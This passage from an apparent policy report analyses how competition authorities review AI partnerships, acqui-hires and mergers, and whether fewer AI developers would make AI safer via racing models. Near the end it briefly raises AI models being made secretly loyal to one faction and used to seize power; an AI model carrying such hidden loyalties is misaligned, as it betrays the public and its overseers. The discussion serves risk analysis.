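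The deal also had to meet the CMA's 25% share test. The CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. With ChatGPT included, Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of British visits to chatbot websites, of which Inflection contributed less than 5 percentage points. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor that had struggled to keep users.

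British officials therefore had the power to review the hiring of one small developer's team, but not a partnership in which Microsoft had invested over $13 billion. Their decisions in five AI cases turned on different parts of the law:

| Deal | Outcome in Britain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer | Not a merger, May 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Merger, cleared in September 2024 | The team and licence formed a business, but a weak competitor |
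| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside merger review, September 2024 | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | Not a merger, November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside merger review, March 2025 | No move from material influence to control |

The CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because the deal did not meet the size tests. The two Anthropic cases therefore do not show that Amazon had more influence than Google.

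Other companies have made deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. In June 2024, Amazon hired the chief executive of the developer Adept to run one of its AI units. That August, Google made a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and rehired its chief executive, Noam Shazeer. He became one of three leaders of work on Google's Gemini models.

In the largest such deal, announced on 24 December 2025, the chip supplier Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, an American start-up that designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, put it at $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia. Both figures are far above the American filing threshold, but according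 to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*, the companies did not file the deal.

Under American filing rules, an exclusive licence counts as the purchase of an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally does not, because the owner can still license the technology to others. Hiring people does not count either. Nvidia can therefore argue that neither the licence nor the hiring in its deal required a filing.

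Groq still exists, but it lost its founder and senior engineers and has been raising $650 million to rebuild, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Nvidia also paid $6 billion to license the "model factory" of the AI developer Poolside and hired 109 of its staff.

### How authorities have responded

American authorities have opened investigations but do not appear to have brought a case against such a deal by December 2026. Linklaters reports that the administration has scrutinised Google's deal with Character.AI. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced on 16 January that the FTC would investigate large technology companies' hiring deals, according to a letter to both competition agencies (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026).

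The Justice Department opened an investigation of Nvidia and Groq shortly after they announced their deal, and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Investigators want to know whether the companies chose the deal's structure to avoid review. American filing rules let officials disregard a device used to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. Nvidia says the deal shows the American system "working as designed to promote innovation".

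Nvidia might not face a large penalty even if it were proven to have broken the filing rules. At the early 2026 rate of $53,088 a day, the fine for a full year's violation would be about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of the deal's price. The Next Web thinks the government is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. An agency could also sue, claiming that the deal harmed competition, but it would have to prove that Nvidia had acquired assets or shares and convince a court that a remedy was still practical.

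The European Commission has treated partnerships and hiring deals differently. Under European law, a merger requires a lasting change of control, and in June 2024 the Commission said Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. It regarded the Inflection deal as a merger because Microsoft had acquired everything needed to take over Inflection's position in the market. The deal fell below the Union's filing threshold, so seven member states asked the Commission to review it. After the Illumina judgment in September 2024, the states withdrew their requests and the Commission dropped the case.

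The Next Web suggests that European law may have a gap because neither licensing a start-up's technology nor hiring its staff is a merger by itself. The Commission's view of the Inflection deal suggests that officials can consider the two together. The bigger obstacle is finding a national authority with the power to review a deal involving a start-up with few European sales and refer it to the Commission. Nvidia's lawsuit over Run:ai could make that harder.

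German law can cover a stake that gives the buyer "competitively significant influence", even without control. It also sets a filing threshold based on the deal's price, intended for valuable companies with low sales, but the target must have substantial operations in Germany. The Federal Cartel Office said in November 2023 that OpenAI had lacked such operations when Microsoft first gained influence. A year later, it agreed with the CMA that hiring Inflection's team could count as a merger, but found that Inflection had also done too little business in Germany.

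China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers deals that give one company control or decisive influence over another by contract or other means. SAMR could use that wording, along with its call-in power, to review a deal that combines licensing and hiring, but it does not appear to have published a decision on one between AI companies. The security review office might also act if a foreign company hired a Chinese team and licensed its technology, because the office's Manus order covered a "project" rather than a company.

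### How much leverage governments lose

Some foreign authorities can still review deals arranged this way. British, German and European officials have all accepted that hiring a team and licensing its technology can amount to a merger. But governments lose much of the leverage that comes from delay, because a company that does not have to file can start work with the new team at once. In the bargaining model above, the buyer gets its gain before the authority can demand anything.

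Authorities can still impose fines or try to change the terms afterwards. They could order a company to license technology more widely, for example, but could hardly force engineers to return to their old employer. They may also learn of a deal too late. The CMA has four months to send a completed merger for an in-depth investigation, starting from the later of the merger and the date it receives the important facts. Microsoft announced its Inflection deal in March 2024, and the CMA cleared it in September, about two weeks before its deadline.

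Governments keep more leverage over partnerships that the companies have to renegotiate, because each new investment or computing contract gives an authority another chance to intervene. The companies also have a reason to keep control rights weak, as Microsoft may have done when it gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board.

A minority investor has much less control over a company than a buyer would. Microsoft provided OpenAI with money and computing and held a licence to its technology, but it could not determine OpenAI's policy. CMA officials found that OpenAI had sometimes acted in ways that did not suit Microsoft, for instance by seeking new investors and pursuing deals with other companies.

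A buyer that makes a hiring deal instead of a takeover loses only some control over the technology it wants. Nvidia's competitors may also be able to license Groq's existing designs, but they will not get the people who moved to Nvidia to improve them. The buyer's main risk is that those people leave, although that can also happen after an ordinary takeover. The buyer also does not get the start-up's brand, customers or future inventions, but it may not have wanted them.

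### Is fear of review the reason?

Companies have reasons besides avoiding merger review to choose these arrangements. Microsoft told the CMA that it did not want to buy Inflection because it already had a chatbot and had no use for the users or trademark of Pi, Inflection's chatbot. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" but also indicated further motives, which the CMA redacted from the published decision. Inflection's founders wanted more resources for their work on consumer AI, while the remaining company planned to concentrate on business customers.

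Partnerships also suit developers that do not want to be acquired. OpenAI's parent was a non-profit that controlled the business, so Microsoft could not simply buy a majority of the votes. Internal documents in the FTC study showed that some companies considered a later takeover possible, while others were less receptive. Fear of merger review is an especially weak explanation for Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, when OpenAI had few sales and the CMA saw no reason to investigate.

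Avoiding merger review is a more plausible explanation for Nvidia's deal with Groq. Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips and was acquiring technology and staff from a competitor. It had already abandoned its purchase of Arm under pressure from several authorities, and SAMR was investigating it over its purchase of Mellanox. Warren and Blumenthal wrote that the Groq deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators", but they had not yet received Nvidia's answers and based their suspicion mainly on the deal's terms.

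If Nvidia wanted to avoid review, the delay alone could have been the reason, even if it expected approval. Suppose buying a start-up outright would be worth $10 billion to a company today but $9 billion after a year's review, while hiring the team and licensing the technology would be worth $8 billion immediately. If a blocked purchase would be worth nothing, the company should attempt to buy the start-up only if it expects at least an 89% chance of approval, since 89% of $9 billion is about $8 billion. If the delay reduced the value of the purchase to $7 billion, the company would prefer the licence and hiring deal even if approval were certain.

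AI products change quickly, so waiting a year for merger review may hurt a buyer more than the risk that regulators will block the deal. That could explain why companies have kept making these deals under an American administration that is more willing to settle merger cases.

Deals for very small start-ups would help test how much merger review matters. If companies also use a licence and hiring arrangement when an ordinary purchase would require no filing anywhere, they must have other reasons for it. If they use it mainly for larger deals, they are more likely to be avoiding review, although larger start-ups also have more products and obligations that a buyer might not want. Nvidia's internal discussions of the alternatives would be more direct evidence, and the Justice Department can demand them.

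## Which authorities could hold up a merger of AI developers or their suppliers

Companies can avoid merger review through hiring deals and partnerships, but two large companies that combine outright have few ways around it. An authority can hold up their merger if it has a legal basis for reviewing the deal and the companies would lose a lot by ignoring the authority. Beijing has little legal basis or leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models in mainland China, but it has much more of both over the chip companies that supply them.

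### Consolidation in 2026

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, in the year's largest merger involving a frontier developer. Elon Musk already ran both companies. SpaceX makes rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service, while xAI develops the Grok models and owns the social network X. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*.

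SpaceX may not have needed anyone's approval for its deal. American rules exempt a deal from filing if the same person controls both companies. Consilium Law, a legal website, notes that neither company has confirmed whether it filed. European approval probably wasn't needed either, because European law requires a lasting change of control. The Clayton Act still applies to exempt deals, so a federal agency or a state could sue afterwards.

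Tesla, Musk's car company, later sought clearance to convert its investment in xAI into SpaceX shares. The FTC ended the waiting period early, and its documents list Tesla as the buyer, Musk as the seller and SpaceX as the acquired company, according to Munene's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance*. American merger filings identify whoever ultimately controls each side, so Musk probably controlled SpaceX for filing purposes but not Tesla. If so, a merger of those two companies would not have qualified for the exemption.

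In June, the FTC also quickly cleared Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, a start-up that makes optical parts for data centres, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC clears Musk to acquire SpaceX alumni startup Mesh Optical Technologies*.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, an AI coding company, began as a partnership. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and work with it on improving AI models. It also obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX dropped the option, it would owe $10 billion in fees, or 17% of the price. The two companies could therefore start working together before they had agreed to merge.

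SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor, subject to regulatory approvals. Telecompaper's *SpaceX agrees to acquire AI coding company Cursor in stock deal* does not name the authorities involved. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the purchase was completed on 14 August. That was too soon for the European Commission to have completed a full in-depth review, which can take 115 working days even without extensions.

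Tesla and SpaceX discussed what would have been the largest merger in corporate history, and in October each company set up a committee of independent directors to consider it. On 7 December, they announced that the talks had ended without agreement on terms, including valuation, according to Xinhua's *Tesla, SpaceX terminate merger talks over valuation disagreements* (2026), so no authority had a deal to review.

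| Deal in 2026 | Size | Outcome | Known merger review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI | $250 billion for xAI | Completed in February | None confirmed |
| Tesla's conversion of its xAI stake into SpaceX shares | A small stake | Cleared in March | FTC, which ended the waiting period early |
| Musk and Mesh Optical | Not known | Cleared in June | FTC, on a fast track |
| SpaceX and Cursor | $60 billion | Completed in August | Approvals required, authorities not named |
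| SpaceX and Tesla | About $3.4 trillion combined | Talks ended in December | None |

### Where developers and suppliers are exposed

Local sales mostly determine where companies have to file a merger, while the harm a government could do to companies that ignored it depends on their local factories, staff and customers. The table compares both for developers and each kind of supplier. American agencies could sue over a merger in any of these groups, so the last column covers only other authorities.

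| Kind of company | China | European Union and Britain | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Best placed to delay a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent developers (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Models not on offer in mainland China | Many customers, and offices | Customers, and offices in Japan and South Korea | EU, Britain |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | No separate sales figure | $1.8 billion of sales through Ireland in 2025 | No separate sales figure; a mobile partner in Japan | EU, Britain |
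| Cloud companies that develop AI (Google, Microsoft, Amazon) | Some sales, with restricted cloud services | Very large sales, and data centres | Large sales, and data centres | EU, Britain, sometimes China |
| AI chip designers (Nvidia, AMD) | Nearly 13% of Nvidia's revenue before recent declines | Large cloud and industrial customers | TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan; South Korean firms supply memory | China, EU |
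| Phone and car chip designers (Qualcomm) | $17.8 billion, or 46% of Qualcomm's 2024 revenue | Carmakers and other customers | Phone makers and chip manufacturers | China, EU, South Korea |
| Chip-design software (Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens) | More than 70% of the Chinese market between them | Siemens' headquarters, and chipmakers that use the software | Some of the largest users of the software | China, EU, South Korea, Taiwan |
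| Contract chip manufacturers (TSMC) | A factory in Nanjing | A factory project in Dresden | Main factories in Taiwan, and one in Japan | Taiwan, China |
| Memory makers (SK hynix, Samsung) | Large factories | Data-centre customers | Headquarters and main factories in South Korea | South Korea, China |
| Chipmaking machines (ASML) | Many chipmaking customers | Headquarters in the Netherlands | TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix as customers | EU, China, South Korea, Taiwan |

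The figures for developers are the hardest to find. OpenAI applied confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026), so the application did not reveal its sales by country. SpaceX's listing documents divide its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion by the country of the subsidiary that made the sale, which may not be the customer's country. American subsidiaries made $13.0 billion of the sales, Irish ones $1.8 billion, Canadian ones $0.8 billion and all others $3.1 billion.

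Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies*, points out that SpaceX publishes no European sales figure. Its Irish subsidiaries' sales nevertheless suggest that it meets the Union's €250 million test (about $280 million in 2025). SpaceX would pass if only a sixth of those sales went to customers in the Union.

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also require companies to notify them of large mergers before closing. The Japanese and South Korean thresholds are lower than the European one, so companies would have to file many AI mergers there. These authorities would have ordinary competition concerns about a deal that affected TSMC, Samsung or their suppliers. They seem less likely to delay an American merger for strategic reasons, because all three governments depend on the United States for their defence. Taiwan could do more damage to the AI industry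 than any other place in the table, but threatening to would endanger the American support it needs most.

### Two American developers with no Chinese sales

Suppose two American developers with worldwide sales of €30 billion and €20 billion agree to merge, and neither sells anything in China. They meet the main EU threshold for merger review if each sells more than €250 million in the EU, which is only 1.25% of the smaller company's sales. Developers of this size are plausible, given that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year.

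The European Commission could investigate a merger on competition grounds alone, without a strategic motive. If five developers had market shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, a merger of the companies with 25% and 20% would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, from 2,250 to 3,250. Under American guidelines, regulators presume harm at that level from an increase of more than 100 points. The companies would probably argue that customers can also use models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, and that counting these would lower every developer's share. The case could depend on whether the Commission accepted that argument.

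An in-depth European review lasts 150 working days, or about seven months, if every extension is used, and the talks that usually precede a filing add to that. AI models can become outdated in that time. A merging developer that gets computing from a competitor could also lose that supply well before the review ends. For example, either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice.

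Britain's CMA could review the merger too. In the Inflection case it measured shares by visits to chatbot websites, and a merger involving ChatGPT would almost certainly meet its 25% test on that measure. But the British government has asked the CMA not to duplicate effective foreign reviews, so it has a reason to let Brussels lead, and the Commission is probably the larger obstacle.

SAMR would receive no filing. It could try to call the deal in for review, but it would need evidence that a merger of two companies without Chinese customers restricted competition in China. It might argue that Chinese developers use the companies' technology indirectly or compete with them abroad. In the bargaining model above, the companies would lose almost nothing by defying SAMR, so they could ignore that argument.

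China's security review would not help much either. Anthropic, for instance, is a Delaware company headquartered in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and has no history in China like Manus's. Officials could put pressure on employees who travel to China, as they reportedly did with Manus's executives, but that would be a diplomatic dispute, without conditions the companies could accept or an approval they could obtain.

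A merger could fail before any authority reviewed it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a special class of share lets Anthropic's founders run the company indefinitely. A buyer would therefore need their consent. The founders are also under little pressure to sell, since Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count.

### A developer and a diversified company with large Chinese sales

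The abandoned Tesla deal resembles a merger between an AI developer and a company that does a lot of business in China. SpaceX owns xAI and works for the American military. Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai and sells cars across China.

Dina (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote in *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* that EU and Chinese regulators would have to clear the merger. Chinese clearance may not be needed, because the filing rules of SAMR, China's market regulator, apply only if at least two of the companies each have Chinese sales above about $112 million. Tesla would easily exceed that threshold, but SpaceX might not, because Starlink is not on sale in China and China blocks X. Some Chinese exporters advertise on X to reach foreign customers. SpaceX would reach the threshold if SAMR counted that income as Chinese sales and it made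 up about 6% of X's $1.8 billion in advertising revenue.

Without a filing, SAMR would have to call the merger in and find a threat to competition in China. In Gold's *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (2026), a former US Justice Department official said that mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain often make it more efficient but can also threaten competition by shutting out rivals. According to the summary in Sina Finance's *美媒：SpaceX与特斯拉的合并或面临反垄断审查* (2026), other makers of electric and self-driving cars could suffer if only Tesla's cars could use Starlink. This concern would be hard to apply to cars sold in China, where nobody can buy Starlink. It could matter to Chinese carmakers' exports, but those customers are outside SAMR's market.

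The investment security office would have had a stronger legal basis. SpaceX planned to offer its own shares for Tesla's, so Tesla's Chinese subsidiaries would have gained a new parent with American military contracts. The office had blocked SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics business in China over a similar change of ownership. If Tesla had bought SpaceX instead, its Chinese subsidiaries would have kept the same parent, and the office would have had a weaker case. Companies can sometimes choose which of them is formally the buyer, so they might be able to avoid one review. Chinese officials could still inspect Tesla's factory in China, fine the company or deny it permits.

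Analysts cited in China Money Network's *Navigating China's Role in Potential Tesla-SpaceX Merger* (2026) expected Beijing to seek access to technology and commitments to keep manufacturing in China. Sharing SpaceX's technology could have broken American security rules, putting the merged company in the same position as Nvidia after it promised to keep supplying China. The analysts thought a firewall might satisfy both governments. It would have to keep SpaceX's defence work separate from the Chinese business and keep data about Tesla's Chinese drivers in China. The two governments would also have to trust each other's enforcement.

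The European Commission could also have had mixed motives. Stanciuc reports that it is spending €15.6 billion on a competitor to Starlink. Requiring SpaceX to open Starlink to other carmakers could have protected competition, helped a European project, or both.

In the United States, a state could have intervened even if the federal agencies did not. States can bring their own lawsuits against a merger, as they may still do over HPE and Juniper. *Texas AG-Elect Threatens Merger Review That Could Rattle Tesla* (Prior, 2026) describes a threat of merger review from the incoming attorney general of Texas. According to Sina Finance, federal action would have depended partly on officials' willingness to confront Musk, a major Republican donor.

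### Two chip suppliers that depend on Chinese buyers

Suppose two American chip suppliers merge. One has annual sales of $20 billion, including $8 billion in China, and the other has $8 billion, including $2 billion in China. Both companies' Chinese sales are far above the $112 million threshold, so they have to file with SAMR, which could draw out the review.

At a profit margin of 30%, the companies together earn $3 billion a year in China. If defying SAMR cost them half of that for five years, they would lose $7.5 billion, plus any fine. Few mergers of this size are worth that much more to the buyer than the price it pays. The companies would probably accept an expensive condition or, as Qualcomm did with NXP, abandon the deal.

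SAMR would also have reasonable competition grounds for intervening, because many of the companies' customers are Chinese electronics makers. It would probably impose its usual conditions on supply, bundling and compatibility, and might add one tied to American policy, as it did with Nvidia.

These companies could not easily give up their Chinese business to avoid merger review there. A chip supplier designs a product once and sells it everywhere, so its main assets in China may be sales contracts and support staff. Another company that took over those contracts would have to buy the chips from the merged company, so Chinese customers would still depend on the same supplier.

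China's market regulator, SAMR, can delay a merger without hurting Chinese factories, because the two companies continue to sell to them as before. Its threat to punish companies that complete a merger without approval is less credible if those factories cannot replace the supplier's chips. Banning the supplier would then stop their production lines, which could hurt Chinese manufacturers more than the merger would.

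### Selling the Chinese business, or closing anyway

Tesla had a more practical way to avoid regulatory obstacles in China than a chip supplier would. It was reportedly considering selling its Chinese business before a merger with SpaceX, according to The American Bazaar's *Tesla-SpaceX merger could face regulatory hurdles over China operations* (2026). China Money Network describes several options, including a spin-off, a sale with a licence to Tesla's technology, and an outright sale to another carmaker. Buyers would be hard to find because Chinese carmakers already have more factories than they need and many foreign carmakers are short of money.

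China's leverage is limited if the owner of a Chinese business can sell it to escape Chinese review. Suppose that a merger would create $40 billion of value and that the Chinese business is worth $100 billion to its current owner. If the owner could sell it for $80 billion, escaping review would cost $20 billion, and the merger would still be worthwhile. If the sale would bring only $50 billion, the owner would lose $50 billion and should give up the merger. China's leverage therefore depends on the discount the owner would have to accept, which is much smaller than the full value of the business. However, the Chinese government can increase that discount, because a buyer would probably need its approval too.

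Separating a local business would do little to solve a competition problem in a merger of AI developers. If two developers merged everywhere except in Europe, Europeans would still lose a competitor unless an independent company kept developing one of the models for them. A developer could give such a company a copy of its model, but without the developer's research staff and computing power, the company would soon fall behind.

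Companies can also close a deal without permission if their contract allows it. Qualcomm did that in China when it bought Autotalks. The purchase was too small to justify giving up Qualcomm's Chinese sales, but it was perhaps worth a fine. Illumina did the same in Europe in 2021, when it bought Grail while the Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission fined Illumina €432 million and ordered it to sell Grail, but had to withdraw those decisions after the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to review the merger.

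Two large developers could not expect to escape that way, because their European sales would clearly give the Commission authority over the merger. If their combined turnover was €50 billion, the Commission could fine them up to €5 billion and order them to separate. They could leave the European market, but they might still owe the fine, and they would lose their customers there, whereas in China they would have none to lose.

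### How decoupling changes China's leverage

Export controls and Chinese industrial policy are reducing some American chip companies' sales in China. A company with less to lose there should find it easier to defy SAMR. But China buys less partly because it has more alternatives, and those alternatives make its threats more believable.

The table shows, with invented numbers, how the two effects could combine for one chip supplier. The expected loss is the annual profit at risk multiplied by the chance that China would carry out a threat.

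| Situation | Annual profit in China | Chance China would act | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyers have no substitute | $5 billion | 10% | $0.5 billion |
| Chinese substitutes are good enough for many buyers | $3 billion | 50% | $1.5 billion |
| Most Chinese buyers have switched | $0.3 billion | 80% | $0.24 billion |

In this example, China's leverage triples while the company's Chinese profit falls by 40%, and that leverage collapses only when most customers have left. Leverage could change differently for a real company, but a fall in Chinese sales does not by itself show that SAMR has lost influence over it.

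For AI chips, Nvidia may be moving towards the last row, because Washington and Beijing have both discouraged its sales in China. Each new restriction reduces what Nvidia would lose by defying SAMR over a future merger. Nvidia still has reasons to cooperate. It hopes to sell more in China if policies change, and SAMR's investigation over Mellanox is still open.

Companies such as Qualcomm that sell less sensitive products will probably remain exposed to Chinese merger review for longer, because American controls have affected phone and car chips much less than AI chips. Sales of chip-design software may also hold up while Chinese alternatives remain weak, but during that time driving out the foreign suppliers would hurt China.

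Beijing could also put pressure on a developer without Chinese sales through its owner or investors. SpaceX probably has few Chinese customers, but Musk also runs Tesla. Chinese officials who disliked a SpaceX merger could delay a permit for Tesla's driving software without mentioning the merger. Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI, does business in China too, so Beijing might be able to threaten Microsoft if OpenAI tried to merge with another developer.

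This kind of pressure would be hard to prove and less reliable than a merger condition. Tesla and SpaceX have different shareholders, and Tesla's directors could not cancel a SpaceX deal to protect the Shanghai factory. Chinese officials would also be punishing a company that employs Chinese workers and buys from Chinese suppliers. None of the merger cases discussed above shows clear evidence of retaliation against a sister business.

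### American threats against foreign regulators

The American government can discourage foreign authorities from holding up a merger by threatening trade retaliation. In September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation, which could lead to tariffs, after the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. A similar threat over a merger would force European governments to weigh the harm the merger could do to their customers against the harm tariffs could do to their exporters.

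The threat would probably work better on Britain than on the EU, because the CMA can quietly decide not to open a review, while the Commission has to publish a decision that competitors can challenge. American pressure might still lead the Commission to accept weaker conditions, especially under its new guidelines, but it could also make concessions harder, because European leaders would not want to appear to give in.

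China is less vulnerable to such threats because it can respond with threats of its own, and it has kept its Nvidia case open despite the trade truce.

Foreign regulators would face none of this pressure if American officials also opposed the merger, as the FTC did when Nvidia tried to buy Arm. Two leading AI developers that wanted to merge would first need American officials to support the deal, or at least not sue to block it.

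## Whether fewer AI developers would make AI safer

Merger review could make AI safer only if the authorities knew which mergers would do so. The usual argument for having fewer developers is that competition makes them rush. A company that spends six more months testing a model may lose the market to one that skips the tests, and a serious enough failure would harm everyone. The usual argument against having fewer is that a single developer, or the government behind it, could gain power that nobody else could limit.

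### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) puts the first argument into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

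A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a competitor succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 know each other's strength, and e is 1. If the leader took every precaution, it would score 0.5, and the other team could win with a safety level just below 0.6. So the leader cuts its own safety, and the other team cuts further. They stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.4. The leader then scores 1.1, which the other team could match only by taking no precautions at all. The leader wins, with a 60% risk of disaster.

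In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.4 but an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8. To win, the other team would have to lower its own safety level below 0.4, and it would get just as much by letting the leader win (half of 0.8, or 0.4). The risk falls to 20%. Doubling the lead to 0.8 at the original enmity would have the same effect.

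The table applies the paper's formulas to a case with µ = 2 and e = 1, averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk here because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five equally ignorant teams, each expects to win one time in five, so taking extra risk adds little to the harm it expects, while cutting safety still improves its chances of winning as much as it would with fewer teams.

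One result is that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A leader that knows a competitor is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, a pressure that is absent when teams know nothing about anyone's capability.

Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. This happens because only teams that know they are weak cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

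### What newer models change

The teams in this model choose their safety once and cannot react to each other afterwards. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each decide when to stop developing. Further development raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop before the risk outweighs the profit from going further. If it takes too long to see that the other has stopped, both may keep developing until disaster strikes.

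So it can be dangerous for developers to know how capable their competitors are, but useful for them to know that a competitor has stopped. Even then, if the firms only partly trust each other, detecting a stop somewhat faster can backfire by giving each a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that two competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would. But the monopolist keeps going as long as the extra profit outweighs the risk to its own business, and it ignores the harm to everyone else. In the older model, by contrast, a lone team would take every precaution because precautions only slow it down, an assumption that makes monopoly look safer than it is.

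*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) When there are more firms, they spend a larger share on speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, since a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. The University of Chicago (2026), where two of the economists work, adds that when there are few firms, giving each more resources may improve safety. A merger that pooled two companies' chips could therefore improve safety in an industry with few firms but reduce it in one with many.

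*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two developers and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so these percentages are not forecasts. The differences between the cases are more informative, though they also depend on the model's assumptions.

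In both models, the first mergers reduce risk the least. Going from five developers to four lowers the risk from 67% to 61% in the last column of the table, and not at all in Gan's model. Going from three to two lowers it from 53% to 42% in the table and from 75% to 53% in Gan's model. Most of the safety gain would come when only two or three developers were left, which is also when a merger would concentrate power the most.

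The risk also depends on which companies merge, so an authority that only counted companies could not tell a merger that lowers the risk from one that raises it. If a third team with a capability of 0.9 is added to the earlier two, at 1.5 and 1.1, the lead is still 0.4 and the risk is still 60%. If the first two then merge without becoming more capable, the lead grows to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If the second and third merge instead and together reach 1.4, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

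A merger that strengthens the leader could also push the developers behind it to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simulated race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. The racing model leaves out this danger because it assumes that a careless team that loses does no damage, whereas a real developer could cause a disaster without finishing first. However, the behaviour of individual players is only weak evidence about companies with boards, lawyers and safety staff.

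### The case for consolidation

AI developers could reach agreements more easily if there were fewer of them. Going from five companies to three cuts the number of pairs that need to trust each other from ten to three. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Officials could also halt development more easily with fewer developers to deal with, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) acknowledges despite describing a US national AI project as very dangerous.

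A merged developer might also have a larger lead, and could use some of that lead to work on safety. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), racing leaves developers less time for safety research at every level of capability, so they reach the next one less prepared. In a second model by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leading firm can develop to a chosen distance beyond what current safety research can handle, then pause until the research or its competitor catches up. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which favours giving one project a temporary monopoly partly for this reason and suggests that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable.

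The third benefit is security. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If five developers each had a 10% chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. With one developer and the same defences, it would be 10%. But a single developer would be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services would try harder to steal its models. It would also have more staff and buildings to protect than any of the five. Consolidation improves security only if the single developer's risk stays below 41% despite these effects.

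### The case against it

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the most detailed analysis of the extreme case, in which all Western development happens in one project. It concludes that centralisation would have very uncertain effects but would probably be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A single project would control more resources than any company does today, and it would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also work more closely with the US government. Someone inside the project could make its models secretly loyal to one person or faction and use them to seize power. Rules could limit the project, but its leaders might ignore them once they had the most powerful technology in the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project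 to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

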